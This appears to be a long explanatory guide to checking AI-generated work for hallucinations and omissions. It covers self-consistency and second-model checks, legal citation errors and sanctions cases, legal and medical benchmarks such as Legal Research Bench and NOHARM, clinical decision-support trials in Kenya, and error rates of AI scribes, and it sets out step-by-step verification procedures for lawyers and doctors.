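Kalai and colleagues tested a basic version on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model kept its first answer. Otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their published accuracy and net scores.

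| Model | Right, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models, but only a third from Claude Opus 4.5. Opus had already abstained on about a third of the questions when it answered each one only once, so it had probably left out many of its weakest guesses. The check also removed some right answers from every model. Even so, 75% of GPT-5's remaining answers were right, compared with 53% before the check.

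Asking a model the same question again doesn't expose an error that it makes consistently. If a model picked birthdays at random, two attempts would agree only once in 365 times. But if it gives the same wrong date 90% of the time, two attempts will both give that date 81% of the time, and five will all give it 59% of the time. Consistent errors can come from a mistake that many pages in the training text repeat. They can also come from a rule that has since changed, so an accountant who asks ten times about a tax allowance may get last year's figure every time.

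Repetition also works best on short answers. To use it on a long memo, someone has to break the memo into separate claims and turn each into a question.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read a draft and flag doubtful statements, which takes little of the professional's time. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) had models write about his life, so that he could recognise every false statement, and then tested how well models could spot known hallucinations. The best judge reached an F1 score of 0.93, which combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A judge with 93% on both would score 0.93.

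The flags are less reliable when errors are rare. If half the statements in a test are false and a judge scores 93% on both measures, it wrongly flags 7% of the true statements. In a draft with 10 false claims and 190 true ones, the same judge would flag about 9 of the false claims and 13 of the true ones. The professional would have 22 claims to check first instead of 200, but most of the flags would be wrong.

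Two models can also share an error. Developers train them on much of the same public text, so both may repeat the same popular mistake or lack the same obscure fact. They also make errors on the same kinds of reasoning. In the grid world, each of the 15 model set-ups that Liu and colleagues tested got about 20–47% of the cause-and-effect questions wrong. If the errors of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were independent, both would be wrong on about 5% of those questions. If their errors fell on the same questions, both would be wrong on 20%. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked from different sources.

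The reviewing model should see the original task and documents, and preferably answer the important questions before it reads the draft. Liu and colleagues found that models often relied on a notice in the simulated world over their own observations, and a confident draft may influence a reviewer similarly. A reviewing model from a different developer will probably share fewer of the drafting model's errors, but it will still share some.

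### Checking claims against sources

A source check uses evidence from outside the model. A program or person divides the draft into claims, finds a source passage for each one and checks whether the passage supports the claim. Unlike repetition, this can expose an error that every model shares.

Language models compare short answers with a reference quite accurately. On a random sample of 240 replies, Moon's main automated grader agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time. Deciding whether a paragraph of a judgment supports a legal argument is much harder, so lawyers should probably expect lower agreement on that task. Artificial Analysis now checks each piece of work against the task's documents in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. An agent gets no credit for work with even one material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

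A model with retrieval can still fail to detect that the documents lack an answer. Two of the three question sets that Nguyen and colleagues used test this, with passages that don't answer the question or with a necessary document removed. Legal and clinical tools that cite real sources still make errors for this and other reasons, and the citations can make a human reviewer too trusting.

A source check also misses errors in the sources themselves. For example, an outdated dose will pass if it is checked against the outdated guideline that recommended it. The check also won't find omissions, such as a contrary precedent, unless the checker does a fresh search.

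### Programmatic tests

A program can settle some questions without judging how plausible an answer sounds. It can add up a column of numbers, convert units, check whether a case number exists in a database or run code. In Liu and colleagues' chess questions, a chess engine determined whether each move was legal, so a persuasive explanation couldn't change the result. The ledger reconciliation described earlier works the same way.

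Programs grade less accurately when a correct answer can take many forms. Moon also graded replies with a fixed program that looked for accepted wordings of the answer. The program agreed with the checked labels on 83.8% of the same 240 replies, and the language model agreed on 97.1%. In a separate sample of 60 replies where the two graders disagreed, the program was right on 10% and the language model on 86.7%. A program is therefore better for checking a total or a date, and a language model or a person is better for checking a paraphrase.

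Work can pass a test and still contain errors that the test doesn't check for. For example, a test of the arithmetic in a load calculation won't detect that the load itself is wrong. If the model that made the mistake also writes the test, it may repeat the same misunderstanding, so the professional should choose the expected result independently, such as from a worked case in a textbook.

### Which signal catches which error

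It makes sense to check the quickest signals first and use the time saved on the claims that would do the most harm if wrong. Those claims need a source check or a programmatic test even when the model sounds certain and gives the same answer every time. The ratings below are judgements based on how each signal works and on the measurements above.

| Signal | Invention that varies between attempts | Error the model repeats | Misread source | Faulty calculation or inference | Omission |
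|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Repeated sampling and semantic entropy | Usually | No | Only if the readings differ | Only if the results differ | Only if another attempt includes the missing item |
| Second model as reviewer | Often | Only if the second model doesn't share it | Often, if it has the source | Sometimes | Sometimes, especially with a checklist |
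| Check against sources | Usually, if a good source exists | Usually, if the source is right | Usually | Sometimes, if the source gives the result | No, without a fresh search |
| Programmatic test | Yes, for facts a program can look up | Yes, for facts a program can look up | Only for exact quotations and figures | Yes, if the test covers it | Only for items on a required list |

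## Checking legal work

Lawyers have an advantage when they check a model's claims against sources, because nearly every legal authority has a public citation that shows where to find it. In 501 U.S. 32, for example, 501 is the volume, 32 is the first page, and "U.S." is the series that publishes the Supreme Court's decisions. A lawyer can look up the case and compare it with the sentence that cites it. How long that takes depends on the kind of error.

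### Which errors are cheap to find

The court cases in this table come from Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) and *Who Checks the Citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026).

| Error | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, cited in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Looking up the citation |
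| False quotation | Three invented quotations in *United States v. Farris* (2026) | Searching the text of the opinion |
| Real case that does not support the point | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on defamation that the opinion does not contain | Reading the opinion |
| Overruled authority | An overturned case cited in *Tolbert v. State* (2026) | A citator, then reading the later case |
| Missing contrary authority | A brief omits a recent decision that went the other way | A fresh search by someone who knows the field |

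A citator is a service, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, that tracks how later courts have treated a case.

The first two errors are easy to find. Free Law Project, a non-profit, lets developers compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its free CourtListener database. But a match shows only that the case exists, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from 2025, most of the cited cases were real, but 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were false. The lawyer had run his drafts through several AI platforms to look for errors, then filed them without reading the result. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false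 quotations or false statements of law.

Language models can do some of the reading. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs written before 2022, and added 300 model-written statements of what a case had decided. On a test portion of this material, a GPT-5 agent with a legal database and web search found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. The GPT-5 agent found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. An agent is therefore useful for a first check, but a lawyer still has to decide which flags are right and read the important authorities the agent didn't flag.

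A citation missing from a free database may still be genuine. In the same test, CourtListener had no match for 132 genuine citations. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%.

### Charlotin's count of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions on AI-generated falsehoods in April 2025. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material and, as exceptions, some in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Vaquill used an October copy of his collection to count the US decisions involving a lawyer, and found 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to then.

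Cases have fallen recently, though the yearly totals don't show it. Worldwide, Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. The fourth-quarter figure will grow, both because the quarter had five weeks left and because some cases are added after the quarter in which they were decided. The database gained 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of them must have been decided in earlier quarters. Courts also rule long after the filing. In the Oregon appeal *Doiban*, the opposing lawyer pointed out the problem in April 2025 and the court penalised it in March 2026, so some decisions from late 2026 concern work done with older models.

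None of these numbers is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The count for US lawyers rose about 26-fold between 2024 and 2026. If the number of AI-assisted filings also rose 26-fold, lawyers were no more careless in 2026 than in 2024. Judges and opponents have probably also become more alert, which would raise the count even if the filings stayed the same.

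The database also contains only errors that somebody caught and a court then wrote about, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out. Misdescribed holdings are harder to catch than invented cases, so the database probably undercounts them. The drop in 2026 could mean that lawyers are making fewer mistakes, that their mistakes are harder to spot, or both.

In many of the cases, the side that made the error had no lawyer. In the October copy, about 885 US entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected UK incidents, of which 64 involved self-represented people and 18 involved lawyers or law-firm teams. Lee warns against reading these shares as comparative error rates.

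The same caution applies to comparisons between firms or tools. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, including solo practices. ChatGPT featured in 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool. We can't tell whether small firms or ChatGPT are unusually risky without knowing how many briefs small firms file and how many lawyers use ChatGPT. Six of the cases involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved Lexis's, so lawyers who buy a specialist product still need to check its output.

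### Tests of research, drafting and contract work

The best-known test of specialist products is now mainly of historical interest, because the products have changed since Magesh and colleagues published it in 2025. They put a preregistered set of queries to commercial legal research tools, some of which their makers had advertised as free of hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the tools failed on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in an earlier study. The tools' failures included answers that cited real sources that did not support them, so the rate of invented cases was lower.

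*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that requires complete research answers. Fifteen practising US lawyers, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed its 413 questions. Agents could search the web and CourtListener for up to three hours per question. Each question had a checklist averaging 9.4 items, and an answer passed only if it met every item and its cited links were valid.

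Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, at 42.9% of the questions. It earned 85.4% of the available marks, so a typical failed answer was largely right but lacked something a lawyer would need. Across all 13 models, answers missed an item of the highest importance on 29.5% of questions. Only 4.3% of answers met the whole checklist but failed because of a bad link, so checking the citations would have left most failures uncorrected. A long search log was not a reliable sign of a good answer. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and passed 15.5%, while Opus averaged 29 calls.

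Models do far worse when they answer from memory. Opus passed only 8.7% of the same questions without its tools. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models for legal authorities without letting them search. Twenty of them gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time on the tasks that depended most on recalling cases.

Drozdov and colleagues did not have lawyers sit the test, so there is no human score to compare with the 42.9%. Lawyers would probably not reach 100%, since those who graded a sample agreed on whether an answer passed only 87.9% of the time. In a Stanford study that did include a human baseline, sixteen law professors answered 40 questions on contract law, then compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups,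 Stanford finds*). The two results are compatible, because an answer can be better than a professor's and still omit an exception that decides the client's case.

The models in *Legal Research Bench* came out between February and June 2026, and newer ones probably do better. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 75.44% on the 262 expert-written questions in Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*. OpenAI now offers a version of GPT-6 Astra configured for legal work, announced in September in *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026). The leading models score about 88% on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, but this is weaker evidence because *LegalBench* tests narrow legal reasoning tasks, and a research memo also requires finding the right law.

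Liu and colleagues tested drafting by giving 92 prompts for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looking up more than 8,000 citations. The share that was invented or attached to the wrong case fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations would contain about two such errors. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so this result doesn't contradict Charlotin's view that better models explain the fall in 2026.

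A legal argument can have good citations and still be weak. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client could have contested, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had set aside.

Contract work has a similarly strict test. Harvey has published a benchmark of more than 1,200 long legal tasks with over 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. In one task, an agent responds to the other side's changes to a services agreement. It works from earlier versions, internal memos and the client's negotiating rules, and fails if it misses one critical problem, as Blockchain News reported. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reported that leading models completed fewer than 10% of the benchmark's tasks in May. An agent can score this low while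 meeting almost all the criteria. If it met each of 60 criteria 96% of the time, independently, it would complete under 9% of the tasks (0.96⁶⁰). A careful lawyer might also miss one point in 60.

### People working with AI

Few trials have tested people and models doing legal work together. The most encouraging is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a randomised trial on debt-collection cases. Courts give default judgments when the defendant does not respond, so the reviewer may be the only person who tests the claim. Reviewers with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate. The assistant gave citations and highlighted passages in the documents.

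Earlier trials summarised in the same paper found gains mainly in speed. GPT-4 made 59 law students much faster at drafting, with little or no change in quality. In another trial, with 206 law students, highlighting the important parts of a complaint cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A reader who doubts a summary still has to find the original words, which a highlight already marks. But both trials tested students rather than experienced lawyers, and a trial with four intellectual-property lawyers measured time saved but not accuracy.

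### Six checks in order

Since a citation that fails an early check may need no further work, the cheapest checks come first:

1. The case exists.
2. The court and date are right.
3. The quotation matches.
4. The holding supports the proposition.
5. The case is still good law.
6. Somebody has looked for contrary authority.

The April 2025 opinion in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, from a federal court in Pennsylvania, discusses a lawyer's brief that cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc.*, 2019 WL 1396975 (Pa. Super. Ct. Mar. 27, 2019). Entering the Westlaw ("WL") number opens a real case, but it is *Dolberry v. Jakob*. The checker therefore has to compare the case names as well as confirm that the number exists. The next step is to search for *Tinch* by name and docket number, because the mistake could be a typing error. Liu and colleagues' agent found more than ten such errors in briefs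 written before chatbots were common.

A citation from a reputable publisher still needs this check. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a citation to a nonexistent case came from Bloomberg Law, according to Charlotin. Westlaw and Lexis carried the full text of the fake *Varghese* case for a few days in 2023 because the judge had attached it to his opinion as a warning and both databases copied it.

The citation fails the second check because the brief cites a decision by Pennsylvania's Superior Court on 27 March 2019, while *Dolberry* comes from a federal trial court in New York and is dated 28 March. Even if *Dolberry* contained helpful words, it could not show what a Pennsylvania appeal court had held. The lawyer should drop the citation unless the search by name finds the right decision, and should check any replacement from the first step.

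A citation from another dispute, *Harris v. Take-Two*, passes enough of the early checks to illustrate the later ones. The plaintiff cited *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, for courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". The case exists at 501 U.S. 32, and the court and year are right. But the quoted words are not in the opinion. A search for "police" finds only a similar phrase about a court's inherent power to police itself.

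A lawyer should replace a false quotation with the opinion's real words, or paraphrase them. Removing the quotation marks is not enough if the sentence is still wrong. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a lawyer in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* removed the quotation marks but left false descriptions of the cases in place.

The fourth check takes a lawyer's judgement. It means reading the facts, the question before the court and the reasoning, as well as the paragraph around the search result. *Chambers* upheld an award of legal fees against a party that had acted in bad faith, so it supports the general point despite the false quotation. A defence brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. That citation would pass the first two checks but fail this one, because the opinion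 does not discuss the rule. According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), support also depends on the jurisdiction, the stage of the proceedings and the status of the source. A dissent, for example, may not be the law even if it contains exactly the right words.

For the fifth check, the lawyer runs *Chambers* through a citator and reads any later decision that limits it. One is *Goodyear Tire & Rubber v. Haeger* (2017), in which the Supreme Court limited such awards to the fees the misconduct caused. *Chambers* is still good law, but someone who wants to recover everything the client spent cannot rely on it alone. The lawyer can't use CourtListener for this check because it doesn't record whether a case is still good law.

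Statutes need the same care. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* and found that the models had trouble with amendments to statutes. The rate of high-confidence errors ranged from 6.7% for ChatGPT to 31.7% for Meta AI, which often applied the pre-amendment rule and rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average.

For the last check, the lawyer has to search again for the best argument against the client, preferably before rereading the model's draft, because there is no citation to start from. Models are weak at this. In *Legal Research Bench*, they passed 20.4% of the questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities, and 29.9% of the rest. A model in a new session can still help by arguing the other side, but the lawyer has to put every case it finds through the first five checks. Someone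 who knows the client's case should also look for arguments the draft omits or points it concedes.

### When both sides file false citations

Opposing lawyers sometimes catch false citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers listed seven decisions that they could not find. But in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a contract dispute over legal fees, both sides' filings cited cases that did not exist, and a federal court in Mississippi sanctioned lawyers on both sides on 8 June 2026. According to Vaquill, the plaintiff's out-of-state lawyer had used generative AI for drafting, and the city's out-of-state lawyer had used an AI tool for research. Neither had verified the citations. Each side's local lawyer had neither drafted nor reviewed the filings.

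An opponent's silence is therefore weak evidence that a citation is sound. Suppose 5% of citations are false, and the opponent checks half of all citations and catches every false one among those. A citation that draws no objection still has a 2.6% chance of being false. Opponents also have little reason to look up a case that doesn't hurt them, and any errors they do find come to light after filing, when they can already damage the client. Lawyers should run all six checks on their own brief before filing it, and at least the first three on the other side's brief, since a false case that nobody challenges can end up in the court's judgment.

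## Checking medical work

The lawyer's sixth check, looking for what a draft leaves out, matters most in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that counts omissions as well as outright mistakes. The 2026 version also tests doctors working with a model.

### How NOHARM scores a plan

The cases came from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers chose 100, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered minor details to protect the patients. For each case, specialists picked ten changes that should make no difference to the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. All the models did worse on these 1,000 variants, so irrelevant details can affect the advice a model gives a doctor.

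Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for the cases, and merging duplicates left 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A doctor should take an action rated 7 or more, and leaving it out counts as harm by omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less counts as harm by commission. The harm is mild for ratings of 7 or 3, moderate for 8 or 2, and severe for 9 or 1, but it counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

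In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue taking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, the weaker of two samples, was to give the next infusion slowly and with extra medication. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the dose and refer her urgently to an allergist, and the automated grader found no errors in this plan.

The overall score combines two fractions, in which a mild item has a weight of 1, a moderate item 8 and a severe item 24:

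precision = weight of appropriate recommendations ÷ weight of all rated recommendations

recall = weight of appropriate actions included ÷ weight of all appropriate actions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a case calls for seven actions with a total weight of 44. If omitted, one could do severe harm, two moderate harm and four mild harm. A plan that leaves out only the first and adds no wrong actions has a precision of 100%, but its recall is only 20/44, or 45%, and its F1 score is 0.63.

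### Why reading the plan is not enough

The study tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have done so in 37%, so even the worst system was safer than no care. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Reading such a plan for mistakes rarely exposes its omissions. Suppose a patient needs ten actions and the plan contains nine, all correct. A reviewer who checks each line will find nothing wrong, however slowly they read. To identify the missing action, they need another source, such as their own assessment or a checklist.

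The omission figures are probably somewhat harsh. The grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which an experienced doctor might provide without being told. The percentages therefore describe what could happen if somebody treated the plan as complete. No patient received the advice in these plans, and the study measured no outcomes. The cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the rates may not apply to hospital wards or to simple complaints such as a sore throat.

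### Doctors with and without a model

In the second part of the study, 101 attending physicians in general practice, internal medicine and similar fields each wrote plans for six of the cases, two under each of three conditions. In one, they could search the internet and use ordinary medical references but no AI. In another, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4. In the third, they could use any resource, including commercial clinical tools. The researchers varied the order so that practice or fatigue would not favour one condition.

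Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap between those who used AI and those who didn't was larger, but it is weaker evidence because physicians chose whether to use AI and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Of the 101 physicians, 72 sent the supplied model any messages, and they averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. Longer conversations were not associated with better plans.

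Even with AI, the physicians scored below many of the systems working alone. The transcripts show that the model often suggested an appropriate action that the physician left out. The physicians also had useful ideas that the model lacked. If they had added all of the model's suggestions to their own plans, they would have outscored both their actual plans and the model's responses in those sessions.

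This doesn't prove that the models are better doctors. The scoring rewards a long and explicit plan, and Wu and colleagues suggest that both physicians and models may not treat counselling and follow-up as part of the answer. A busy physician might write "treat and review" and know what the review involves. But some of the missing items were real clinical actions shown on the physicians' screens, and brevity is a less convincing explanation for leaving those out.

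Earlier trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one randomised trial, GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. In a later trial on managing patients, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

### What happened in real clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial with real patients in 16 primary-care clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients on their own, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool read their notes as they typed and gave advice automatically.

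Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician the result favored the tool, with an odds ratio for failure of 0.77. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a benefit. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

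Notes and treatment plans did improve, which is consistent with an earlier study of the same clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by OpenAI and Penda Health, compared visits with and without AI Consult. iAfrica reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Fewer documented errors may not change 14-day outcomes much, because most primary-care patients recover anyway. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Catching one serious problem can matter enormously to a family but barely change the average outcome. For example, one clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer an infant with a heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home.

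The clinicians' handling of warnings may also have limited the benefit. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was justified in only 284 cases.

Clinicians also accepted bad advice. The same team had reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). Physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). In 67 of these, more than half, some or all of the harmful advice reached the final record, so clinicians were not reliably filtering it. The tool reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118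 visits. That was only about a fifth of the visits with such a risk, but still more than the number in which the tool added one. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice.

Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which is now old. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but that alone wouldn't make clinicians act on a good alert.

### Errors in AI-drafted visit notes

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which listens to the visit and drafts the note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report on a pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis assessed 356 drafts of their own visits:

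| Problem | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 18.0% |
| Fabrication | 11.5% |
| Something from the visit wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% |
| Any error with a risk of serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed. The omission rate is probably an underestimate, because the physicians judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. Nobody would have counted a symptom that the scribe left out and the doctor forgot.

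Doctors made no edits to 14.9% of the drafts that had editing data. If serious errors were as common in those as in the assessed drafts, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have entered the record unedited and with a serious error. The true number of notes with serious errors could be lower, because doctors may be more likely to leave good drafts unedited, or higher, because an edited note can still contain the error.

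AI scribes look worse in tests with simulated visits. In a Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five visits. Blinded raters scored the human notes higher for every visit (University of Washington, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale (epocrates, *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care*, 2026). According to NEJM Clinician, some recordings were difficult because of accented speech, background noise or speakers wearing masks. The clinicians heard the same recordings, but they probably wrote more carefully for a study than they would at the end of a busy clinic day.

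*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) found errors in the notes of all 20 AI scribes that the province had approved. Nine fabricated information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about mental health. These figures count products, so they don't show how often each one makes errors. Every product processed the same two recordings, so one indistinct drug name could account for all 12 drug errors. The tests took place before the province recommended the scribes in 2024, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), and current versions may be better. The audit's findings about purchasing are more damning. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, and a product could win approval with a zero for accuracy.

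Plausible drug errors are more dangerous than obvious ones because nobody can spot them by reading the note alone. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an obvious error at a Dutch clinic, where an AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg", or plant care. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, only 2% of entries in simulated medication histories were wrong, but the errors included a 145 mg tablet recorded as 160 mg and a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies.

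An AI scribe can also repeat an interpreter's omission. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that when an interpreter left something out in a simulated visit, one scribe's note had the same omission in six of nine cases and another's in seven. The doctor can't recover the missing words from the note, and can recover them from memory only if the doctor speaks the patient's language, so the doctor needs to confirm important points with the patient during the visit.

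### Specialised tools or general models?

In NOHARM, the clinical tools with retrieval had the lowest rates of severe errors and outscored the four best general models as a group. A specialised tool, OpenEvidence, also did better than general models in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost far more often than it won.

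Vishwanath and colleagues had found that general models outperformed specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, in a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*. Each study's design could have favoured its winner. The *Nature Medicine* study used questions from a hospital's ChatGPT service, and 12 physicians from one institution scored each answer separately against set criteria. Feng and colleagues took their main questions from OpenEvidence and had specialists choose between two answers. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. On questions from HealthBench, a separate public benchmark, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14 points.

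Retrieval also varies in quality, so a specialised clinical tool may do better or worse than a general model. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, tested a conventional set-up and found that only 21.8% of the passages it retrieved were relevant. With those passages, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were factual fell from 68% to 62%. Better searching and filtering helped most models, but not the two strongest, which did as well without retrieval.

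The evidence slightly favours the best clinical tools for consultations like those in NOHARM, but it doesn't settle which kind of model is better for other work or among models released since the summer. Asking for a complete plan improved the general models' results in NOHARM but worsened the clinical tools' results, probably because the clinical tools already had detailed instructions from their makers. A clinic can compare both kinds on its own past cases, using the wording its doctors would use.

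### A checking procedure

These findings suggest four steps, although none of the trials tested them together:

1. Write a short plan before reading the model's.
2. Compare the two plans in both directions.
3. Go through an omission checklist for the presenting problem.
4. Check every dose, allergy and interaction in a reference source and the patient's record.

The first step gives the doctor a list that the model has not influenced. This step need not make the model's advice less useful. Bokov and colleagues report that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. A doctor checking an AI-drafted note can do the same by writing down the drugs, doses and main symptoms before opening the draft.

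Comparing in both directions means checking first for points that only the model raised, then for points that only the doctor raised. The doctor should give a reason for rejecting any of the model's suggestions, even if only a few words, because the physicians in NOHARM dropped many good ones.

The checklist covers what both may have forgotten. A clinic can prepare one for each of its commonest problems from current guidelines, with questions such as these:

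- Which dangerous causes could explain the symptom, and what would rule out each one?
- Which test results does the doctor need before treating?
- Do pregnancy, age, kidney or liver function, or a weak immune system change the usual treatment?
- Does the patient need to stop or change a current medicine?
- Does a specialist need to see the patient, and how soon?
- What should the patient watch for, and when should they come back?
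- Who will act on results that arrive after the visit?

For chest pain, the second question would name troponin. A second model can also look for gaps. In NOHARM, having a model review another model's plan worked better than having it review its own, but the average gain was only 2.6 points, so a second model supplements the checklist rather than replacing it.

### One consultation

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has had burning pain on passing urine for two days. She takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Her doctor writes a plan, then asks a model for one:

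| Action | Doctor | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about fever, vomiting and pain in the side | Yes | No | Keep, since these suggest a kidney infection |
| Urine test and culture | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Antibiotic | Nitrofurantoin | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Look up both |
| Check latest kidney function | No | Yes | Add |
| Kidney scan | No | Yes | Reject, since nothing in the case calls for it |
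| Explain when to come back | Yes | No | Keep |

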